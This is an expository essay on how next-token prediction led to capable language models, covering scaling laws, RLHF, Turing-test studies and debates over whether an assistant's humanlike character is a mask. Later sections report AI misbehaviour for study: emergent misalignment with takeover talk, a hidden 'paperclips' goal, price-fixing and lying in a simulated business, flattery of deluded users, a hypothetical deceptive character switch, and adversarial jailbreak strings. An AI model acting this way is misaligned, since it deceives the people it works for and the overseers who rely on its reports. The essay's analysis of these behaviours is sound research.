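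In his 2010 paper, Chalmers considered uploading people who had already died, which he called reconstructive uploading. A future superintelligence would gather a person's writings, recordings, medical scans and genetic material, along with other people's memories of them, and build a system that works as the person's mind did. He admitted that such records seem limited, but thought they might still allow a good deal of reverse engineering because human minds can vary only within certain bounds. He joked that he was writing about the subject in the hope that our successors would reconstruct him.

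He was much less sure that the result would be the same person. He reasoned that if he had an identical twin, a reconstruction of him would in effect also be a reconstruction of the twin, and it might be more natural to see it as a third twin waking up. The worry also applies to text. If two people would have written the same letters, no one could tell from the letters which of them a machine had copied, or whether it had copied what went on in either of their heads.

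Chalmers's proposal is less useful as a forecast of how AI would develop, since he assumed that a superintelligence would do the reconstructing.

### Imitation as a way to make AI safe

Between 2012 and 2015 Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who later criticised Hanson's timelines, wrote about systems that would choose their actions by predicting what a particular person would do or approve of. This kind of imitation offered a response to Bostrom's worry about goals, since programmers who cannot define happiness would not have to define it for a system that predicts what a sensible person would do next.

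The two versions have different weaknesses. Suppose a small company uses such a system to negotiate a lease. If the system predicts what the owner would do, it negotiates about as well as the owner, mistakes included. If it looks for the offer the owner would approve of most, it may find a better one the owner would never have thought of. But it may also find an offer that only looks good, and that risk grows as the system gets better at finding offers that win approval.

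These proposals concern how to use a powerful predictor, and they would apply to any system that could predict people well, however it was built. A reader who took them seriously in 2015 would have been prepared for machines that act by imitating people, but would have had to read Shannon and Mahoney to find the idea of building such machines by predicting text.

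## How predicting text produced general abilities, 2018 to 2022

In *On being wrong about AI*, a blog post from December 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled thinking in 2014 that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying this, and supposed they had a good reason he didn't know.

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, trained their first GPT model to predict the text of books, then trained it again on labelled examples of each task they wanted it to do, according to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023). They found that their next two models could do many tasks without the second round of training.

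### How a network learns to predict

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one. Common words get their own token, while rarer words are split into several. OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Tokens averaged 4.3 characters in the web text used for its successors.

The network takes in the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A simple formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

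The loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. This is the length of the code a good compressor would use for that token. The computer then works out whether slightly increasing each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In a typical run in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the computer made 250,000 updates, each using about half a million tokens.

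When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the computer draws each new token at random according to the network's probabilities.

### What the loss rewards

Suppose half of the people who write "The kettle has boiled, so I'll make the" continue with "tea", a quarter with "coffee" and a quarter with "soup". The table gives the average loss of three models on this sentence.

| Next word | Share of writers | Model early in training | Model nearly sure of the favourite | Model that matches the writers |
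|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 50% | 25% | 98% | 50% |
| coffee | 25% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| soup | 25% | 50% | 1% | 25% |
| Average loss, in bits | | 1.75 | 3.34 | 1.50 |

The model that is nearly sure of "tea" makes the best single guess but has the worst average loss, because its loss is more than six bits whenever someone makes coffee or soup. No model can average less than 1.5 bits in this example, because different writers choose different words.

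This average is the cross-entropy loss. If *P* stands for the writers' probabilities and *Q* for the model's, it splits exactly into two parts:

−sum of *P*(*w*) log *Q*(*w*) = H(*P*) + D(*P* ‖ *Q*)

H(*P*) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor. D(*P* ‖ *Q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers'. The early model's loss of 1.75 bits is 1.5 bits of entropy plus 0.25 bits of divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same (*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, 2026). Training can reduce only the divergence, so the loss is lowest when the model produces each possible continuation of a text as often as the people who wrote such texts would.

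The updates push the model towards this match. When a writer chooses "tea", an update raises the score of "tea" in proportion to 1 − *p*, and when a writer chooses something else, it lowers the score in proportion to *p*. The early model has *p* = 1/4, so half the documents push the score up by 3/4 and half push it down by 1/4, for an average push of 1/4 upwards. At *p* = 1/2 the pushes cancel. A real network matches only roughly, because it uses the same weights for every sentence and can't adjust each score separately.

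A perfect predictor of human text would copy people's errors as faithfully as their knowledge. If one writer in ten misspells a word, it would misspell the word one time in ten. It would also have to match human writing in every context, including chemistry lectures, divorce petitions and French lessons. A network can lower its loss a little by learning which words are common, but to lower it further it has to capture more of what the writers knew.

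### GPT-2 and tasks hidden in web pages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. At first, the company released only a much smaller version, for fear of misuse.

The researchers wanted varied text of reasonable quality, but having people check a whole crawl of the web would have cost too much. They instead took pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, if the link had earned at least three "karma" points from other users. This left about 8 million documents.

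Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explained why predicting text might teach a network to do tasks. People describe tasks in words and then carry them out in the same document. One page in the training text quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A network that gives "parfum" a high probability at that point has in effect translated a word. The web contains similar demonstrations of summarising, answering questions and many other tasks, which nobody wrote for a machine.

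OpenAI tested GPT-2 without any further training. It scored 55 on CoQA, a reading comprehension test in which systems answer a series of questions about a passage and are scored on how much their answers overlap with people's. That matched or beat three of four earlier systems, all of which had learned from the test's more than 127,000 training examples. GPT-2 could also translate a little between French and English, even though its training text held only about 10 megabytes of French because OpenAI had tried to filter out languages other than English.

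GPT-2 still performed poorly on many tasks. It answered about 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real queries to a search engine. Its mistakes on another test, LAMBADA, show how predicting text differs from doing what a person wants. In this test, a model must predict the last word of a passage. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were valid continuations of the sentence but could not end it, and nothing in the passage indicated that the next word had to be the last.

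GPT-2 was evidence that a network learned many tasks at once by predicting text, but weak evidence that it would ever learn them well. Still, Radford and colleagues reported that larger versions did better across the tasks, and that even the largest had not yet learned all it could from its training text.

### The first scaling laws

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them also at OpenAI, measured how quickly prediction improves with size. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Where text and training time were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

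L(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076, where *N*c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13

Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Similar laws held for the amount of text and for computing power. The layout of the network mattered far less. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

A developer could keep the same design, pay for more computing and text, and know roughly what loss to expect. For example, the formula predicts that loss falls by about 30% from GPT-2's size to 175 billion parameters, if there is enough training text for the larger model. This counted against the view in the 2008 debate that progress would have to wait for a better architecture.

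The gains also require large increases in computing power. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by only about 11%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such scaling laws as descriptions of the range researchers have tested, not as universal theorems. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their law had to fail somewhere, because a pure power law falls towards zero, while the loss can't fall below the entropy of language, which is above zero.

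"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also left open how much a lower loss would improve a model's abilities. It warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide seemingly sudden changes in ability, just as an economy's steady growth rate doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, tested both points. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020), on the order of a thousand times the gigabyte of language that Mahoney estimated a person processes in a lifetime. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person, but GPT-3 needed far more. Of its training examples, 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages linked on Reddit, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia (figures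 are rounded). As computing power grew by another factor of a hundred, the loss deviated only slightly from the predicted trend.

The main finding was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user supplies. To get an anagram solved, a user could type in a few dozen scrambled words with their solutions, then one more scrambled word, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, and it avoided the difficulty GPT-2 had with LAMBADA. After seeing a few passages with the last word filled in, GPT-3 supplied the right word for a new passage 86% of the time, compared with 76% without examples.

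| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% for a system trained on the test that could also search 21 million documents |
| Analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% | 57% for the average applicant |

Arithmetic was the clearest case of the jumps that Kaplan and colleagues had warned about. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition and subtraction right only half the time, and harder sums less than 10% of the time. The full model got 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition. Nobody could have predicted this from the loss curve. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions, so the model can't have memorised more than a few of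 the answers. It also made mistakes that people make, such as forgetting to carry a one.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises one it met in training. The paper's best evidence for learning came from artificial puzzles that are unlikely to occur on the web. When a random symbol was inserted between every two letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word about 8% of the time without examples and 67% with them. Recognition could still explain some of this, because people play with words online.

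GPT-3 also had odd gaps. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never spell a word backwards. The spelling failure is less surprising given that the network receives a whole word, or a large part of one, as a single token and has to learn indirectly which letters the token contains.

In another experiment, about 80 Americans per model tried to tell real news articles of around 200 words from generated ones. They were right 86% of the time when the generated articles came from a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time when they came from GPT-3, which is close to guessing. This test was much easier for a model to pass than Turing's imitation game, where the interrogator could ask follow-up questions.

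### How much text a model needs

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to train bigger models, and suggested that big models might matter more than big data. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Several companies followed this advice and trained ever larger networks on about 300 billion tokens each.

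DeepMind's researchers found that this was a mistake. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to be. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

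L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

The formula follows the split between entropy and divergence. *E* estimates the entropy of text, and the other two terms estimate the divergence that remains because the network is too small or was trained on too little text.

To test the result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The table applies the formula to both models, using values from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which corrected the original fit. Losses are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

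| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Entropy of the text | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Loss from too small a network | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from too little text | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Predicted loss per token | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Despite a difference of only 0.03 in loss, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style tests in 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60.0%. Most of the loss is entropy, which no model can remove, so a small change in the total can be a large share of the part that models can still reduce.

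If a token averages 4.3 characters, the entropy estimate of 1.82 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per character, at the bottom of the range Shannon found for human guessers. The comparison is rough because Hoffmann's team split its text into tokens differently. The estimate is also unsettled, since Hoffmann and colleagues first put it at 1.69, and Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, could not get a meaningful figure for language.

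Developers could use the formula to decide how to divide a budget between model size and training text before an expensive run, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further researchers extrapolated beyond the models used to fit it. The 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some developers train a small model on far more text than the ratio calls for, because it will be cheaper to use.

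Forecasts of ability were less accurate than forecasts of loss. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score for each of the next few years. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla passed the 2023 figure in March 2022, fifteen months early. The forecasters had good records, a precise question and two years of published scaling laws to consult, and they still underestimated progress, which is a reason to judge those who wrote in 2008 less harshly.

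Hoffmann's result also made human writing more valuable than Kaplan's had suggested. It implied that a compute-efficient model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens. Hanson had argued that a capable machine would need a huge stock of content, and developers now had an estimate of its size.

### From a predictor of everyone to one conversational partner

A model that has learned to continue any document is awkward to talk to. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story, it often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies. They fixed this by putting three news articles before the headline.

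Probability theory explains why that works. An ideal predictor has to weigh up the kinds of writer who might have produced the text so far:

P(next | text) = sum over writers *a* of P(*a* | text) × P(next | text, *a*)

Suppose a model sees only a headline, which has an 80% chance of coming from Twitter and a 20% chance of coming from a newspaper. If replies follow headlines 90% of the time on Twitter and never in a newspaper, the model should give a reply a 72% probability. If the user then puts three articles before the headline, reducing the chance that the text comes from Twitter to 2%, the probability of a reply falls to 1.8%, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

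Long prompts are a clumsy way to get a helpful author every time. In March 2022 Long Ouyang, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which described a more lasting method. It has three stages:

1. About 40 contractors write good answers to users' requests, and the model trains on these by ordinary prediction. This is instruction tuning, and it is still imitation, though of a small and carefully chosen set of texts.
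2. The contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A second network learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts the rankings, so that P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). A lead of 1.1 points, for instance, means that a rater should prefer A about 75% of the time.
3. The model writes new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards those with high scores. A penalty grows as its probabilities diverge from those of the model from the first stage, which discourages it from chasing high scores with strange text.

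Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The first stage of training used only about 13,000 requests. That is too little to have taught the model much about law or cookery, so it more plausibly made the model reliably use what it had learned in pretraining. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was trained in a similar way. It responded to users as a single polite assistant, whereas GPT-3 could write as many different authors.

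In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a pretrained model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to events that those laws govern. Just as the laws of physics make a stone fall without having goals, a model could produce a schemer on one page and a saint on the next without having the goals of either. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, and argued that older categories, such as an agent with goals or an oracle that answers questions, fit the characters better than they fit the model. This directly challenged the forecasters' habit of asking what "the AI" would want.

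Murray Shanahan, who had mapped the space of possible minds in 2018, reached a similar view with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They asked readers to imagine a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot "thinks of" an object. A person who plays fairly picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot made to regenerate its final answer may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. The chatbot maintains a range of possible characters with different objects in mind, and the random choice of tokens narrows the range to one as the game goes on.

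Both accounts fit a newly pretrained model best, because it has been trained only to match text. Reinforcement learning moves the model away from matching text and towards one character, which makes it harder to say that the character is only one role among many. Shanahan and his co-authors pointed out that a chatbot only playing a character with a survival instinct could still do real damage if it had access to email or a bank account.

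### Who changed their minds, and when

In 2009 Aaronson told Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years. During the pandemic he saw what the new models could do and "updated, hard", then took a post at OpenAI to work on safety. In 2023 he admitted that he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, but he still knew of no principle from which he should have predicted what happened. He added that Yudkowsky had been looking for a revolutionary insight and hadn't expected the advances to come from scaling up neural networks either.

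Aaronson asked his readers whether, in 2010, they had foreseen the boom. The AI researcher Ernie Davis hadn't foreseen it in 2010, in 2016 or even in 2019, the year GPT-2 came out. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that researchers in 2010 thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory implied such progress "should have been impossible" with any foreseeable method. One anonymous reader thought a chatbot boom had looked plausible from 2019, but that nobody could have predicted its course before the invention of the transformer in 2017.

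In 1983 the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, then an obscure advocate of neural networks. Like most people in the field, Wright assumed that someone would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. Cyc was built on the same assumption. As Wright (2026) recounted in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, he realized only in 2023 that he had it backwards. He changed his mind because of a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that language systems work much better when people put in "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever", and that the systems still end up with plenty of it.

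These are recollections that people volunteered, so they don't show how common such changes were, but they do suggest that results persuaded people where arguments had not. Aaronson had the idea of training on the whole internet in 2014 and set it aside, and Hinton's lecture was public for five years before Wright drew the lesson from it.

Most of the persuasive evidence came from models that imitated human text. Models in 2026 still begin by learning to predict text, but their developers have since added a great deal of training that rewards results, without human examples to copy.

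## The humanlike surface of language models and what lies under it

A machine can resemble people in how it talks, what it chooses, what it wants or how it works inside, and resembling them in one of these ways doesn't guarantee resembling them in the others. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected machine minds to be alien mainly in their motives and inner workings. The research from 2025 and 2026 offers much better evidence about how machines talk than about either.

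### Conversation

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested several programs with Turing's imitation game. An interrogator had two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a program, and five minutes to decide which was the person. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people hired online. They completed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

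The language models received one of two prompts. A bare prompt explained that this was a Turing test, told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied useful facts such as recent news. A persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen also entered ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. They later repeated the experiment with a 15-minute limit. The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the human.

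| Program | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, bare prompt | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human more often than the 50% expected from guessing, so they found it more convincing than the real people it played against. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Some who judged ELIZA to be human thought a modern AI would never be so rude. Interrogators were right more often when they relied on what a player didn't know, but GPT-4.5's persona was a slangy nineteen-year-old, whose ignorance would seem plausible.

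Most interrogators made small talk, and only 12% asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Asking about human experiences was one of the least useful strategies, perhaps because models learn from the many things people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or ordered the other player to ignore all previous instructions, though the people who tried this may have been more skilful.

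The result also holds in Finnish, which has far less text online. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish language and culture would expose a model, but its judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Speech was harder to fake, and in *Human or Machine?* (2026) human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time.

Moravec's imagined mimic would have had to imitate one particular person for an audience of friends, which is harder still. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's private messages. The author's friends and colleagues chatted with the author and the system together, and picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system and a friend both imitated the author, and the system won seven. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable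 from chance.

### Choices in psychology experiments

Psychologists check for likeness differently, by giving a model the same experiments as people and comparing their choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur for this purpose and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 experiments with about 60,000 participants. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and the participant's choices so far.

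Centaur predicted human behaviour well, and its internal activity came to match human patterns more closely during training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recounts that Centaur's makers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how people learn, plan and decide. Critics objected that matching behaviour does not amount to explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even data that did not come from people.

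Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, questioned whether Centaur even behaves like a person. They distinguished predicting someone's next choice from making a whole series of choices independently. Suppose a woman plays two slot machines 100 times. She picks the left one for 55 rounds, notices it has stopped paying, and switches to the right one for good. A forecaster who always predicts "the same as last time" gets 98 of her 99 later choices right, but a player who followed that rule would never switch.

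Centaur had some of this weakness. In a game whose payoffs reversed after 50 rounds, it predicted choices better than ordinary Llama, but it adapted less when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it predicted came from a simple mathematical model of learning, so the comparison with people is indirect. A second game used real human data. People explore more when they have more turns left to use what they find, but Centaur did not reproduce this, although its training had included the game. It also made far more mistakes than people on a card-sorting test that was new to it.

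In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) later assembled a larger collection, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Centaur's extra training also improved its predictions on new tasks, which counters the suspicion that it had only learned its training experiments. But this was again a test of prediction, so it doesn't address Namazova and colleagues' objection.

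The larger collection mainly served to compare models before and after post-training. Models straight from pretraining almost always predicted human responses better than the assistants that developers made from them. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with rules of thumb and biases, which a model picks up from text and then loses when developers reward it for correct answers.

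The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But they grew with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the pretrained versions became better at predicting people. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a similar shift in prose from ordinary human text towards a recognisable assistant style.

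This fits the Turing test results, in which GPT-4.5 was much less convincing without a persona. A persona prompt makes a model sound human again, but the model may still not choose as people do. When Binz and colleagues gave models a participant's age, nationality, education and other details, the models predicted that person's responses hardly any better.

### What a bad example does to a model's character

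A model's motives are harder to observe than its choices. One experiment accidentally changed the motives a model expressed, and perhaps the motives themselves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about people or politics. Yet when the researchers asked the new model open-ended questions on other subjects, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

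*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a character-based explanation for why training on bad code can lead a model to talk of world domination. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They start from the idea, also found in the simulator accounts of 2022 and 2023, that a model learns to write many characters in pretraining. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is, and people who secretly sabotage code are more likely than others to wish people harm.

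Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is a careful programmer, with a 1% chance that it is a malicious one. A careful programmer leaves a serious hole in one program in a thousand, and a malicious one does so in every second program. After a single bad example, the chance that the Assistant is malicious is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.83

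If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would supply it equally often, so the example would provide no evidence about character and the chance would stay at 1%. Consistent with this, when researchers kept the same code but rewrote the requests to ask for the security holes, the trained model did not become broadly malicious. A real network needs many examples and does not literally keep such a list of probabilities. Marks and colleagues themselves think a strict version of this account goes too far.

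The same reasoning explains why a model trained to use archaic names for birds began giving the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Old bird names are good evidence about when a writer lived, even though they are no reason to believe anything about American politics.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that bad training does broad but uneven damage, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They could partly predict a model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity before that training. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on associations the model already had.

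Language models also learn characters from stories about machines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". They think it is extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded this aim. The model could express it because people had written about it. Making paperclips is a stock goal in writing about AI takeover, and Bostrom made it famous as an example of how alien a machine's aims could be.

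None of this proves that a model wants what it expresses. But developers now give models tasks in which they act as well as talk. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, both familiar human offences.

### Inner workings

Researchers can partly test whether a model's behaviour comes from a character it has learned by looking inside the network. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits the network's activity into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and co-workers used it in 2025 on versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned, and found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active than it had been before the misalignment. Strengthening the feature made the model's answers worse, and suppressing it made them better. In ordinary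 text, the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The network had therefore learned at least part of the mechanism behind the bad behaviour from writing about people.

Other behaviour has no such human explanation. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used calculations on a network's internal numbers to search for text that would make it comply with harmful requests. The strings they found look like scraps of broken code and grammar advice. Adding one to a request could get a model to help, though such gibberish would not make even a malicious human character more willing to do so.

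Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit bugs in the network that spoil its portrayal of the Assistant, much as an author might write a character badly when drunk. They may well be right, and their account of the character would then still hold. But their explanation also implies that the system producing the character has weaknesses unlike a person's, so someone can understand the Assistant well and still fail to predict what the system will do.

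### The dispute over what is behind the character

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the humanlike voice is a performance by something alien. On the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask whether training on human data makes an AI more inclined to care about human concepts, and answer "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare the effect to letting monkeys at typewriters aim for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their typing errors. The monkeys' chances improve enormously but remain hopeless. A model may have concepts of love and kindness because it needs them to predict text, but Yudkowsky and Soares think its behaviour comes from a tangle of internal forces. Even if some of these forces involved kindness, they would probably not lead the model toward what people mean by it. Another page on the site, *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what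 humans say?*, adds that training reinforces any pattern of thought that works well, wherever it came from.

In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares explained why a model's good behaviour does not reassure him. Early humans ate well because they liked sweet and fatty food, but once their descendants could build factories, the same taste led them to make Oreos and Doritos. An observer of the early humans could not have told whether they cared about health or only about flavour, because both would have led to the same meals. Likewise, a model might care about being helpful, or about something that merely coincides with helpfulness during training. Soares concludes that only cases where these two motives would lead to different behaviour count as evidence.

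Soares's main example is chatbots that encourage users' psychotic delusions. A chatbot asked about such a person in the abstract will say that they should get some sleep, but in an actual conversation it may tell the person that they have a special destiny. Soares attributes this to a drive that nobody wanted, perhaps one for approval. He may be right, but many people also flatter others when they know better, so the example does not show that the drive is alien.

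Barnett and colleagues complained that a book with such a title should have been full of evidence for its claim but was not. Cannell and Pope, who replied to Yudkowsky in 2023, go further and expect systems that learn from human text to think in broadly human ways. Marks and colleagues are less committed, but they give a reason to expect partly humanlike motives as well as concepts. To predict stories and arguments, a network has to learn how people pursue goals. Post-training then has to produce a character with goals, and adapting what the network already has is easier than building something new. They compare this with evolution, which made wings and flippers out of the same forelimb bones.

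Marks and colleagues' argument depends on how much post-training adds. AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue victory without any human games to copy, so reward alone can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a human character. Marks and colleagues accept that much more reward-based training could produce such behaviour in a language model.

There is a range of possibilities for what lies under a language model's humanlike surface. At one end, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. A popular cartoon depicts this view as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a smiling mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

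An intermediate possibility is that the network has no overarching plan but has learned to switch characters when this earns reward. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be honest in saying he doesn't know, but users would still be misled about what the model knows. Anyone who checked only whether each character was honest would miss this deception.

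Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rejects the comparison with living creatures. In an October 2025 post, quoted in Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, he wrote that leading research on language models "is not about building animals. It is about summoning ghosts." In an interview that month, excerpted by Willison (2025), he said that brains came from a very different process and that he was hesitant to take inspiration from them. He suggested that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. A plane flies without flapping, and a language model may likewise do much of what a mind does by other means. The image also suits a system that comes from human records and has never had a body or a childhood. But it leaves open what goals such a system would have, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

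### What would separate the two views

An experiment by Marks and colleagues seemed as if it might show what lies behind the Assistant. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will get a probability problem, a kind of task it tends to choose, or have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. Heads meant the probability problem. They stopped the message just before the result and had the network continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the network was usually more likely to write the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the same network before post-training was close to even.

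So the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. This could be because the network itself has preferences, as the shoggoth view holds, or because the character's traits have spread to everything the network writes, which would fit the operating system view. The experiment rules out that an assistant is still a pure predictor of text, but it is consistent with both explanations.

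Other observations could do more, as the following table shows.

| What to look for | Expected if the character is a mask | Expected if learned characters supply the motives | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How models misbehave | Aims that fit no human or fictional type | Spite, greed, flattery and other familiar faults | Mostly familiar faults |
| What drives goal-seeking inside the network | Machinery that works behind every character and does not come from human text | Machinery for characters, left from pretraining | Much reuse; in one study, under 1% of features were new after post-training |
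| The effect of much more reward training | Character predicts behaviour less and less well | Character remains a good guide | Marks and colleagues noticed no decline during 2025 |
| Behaviour once a system no longer needs human approval | Helpfulness breaks down | Behaviour stays in character, for better or worse | None |

Humanlike faults are weaker evidence than they seem that a language model is humanlike underneath. A system with alien aims that was good at playing a person would also make humanlike mistakes, and it would have a reason to hide its other aims. But if people who think the humanlike surface is a mask explain every such fault this way, no behaviour could count against their view. Evidence from inside the network is more promising, because a hidden aim has to be represented somewhere to guide what the system does.

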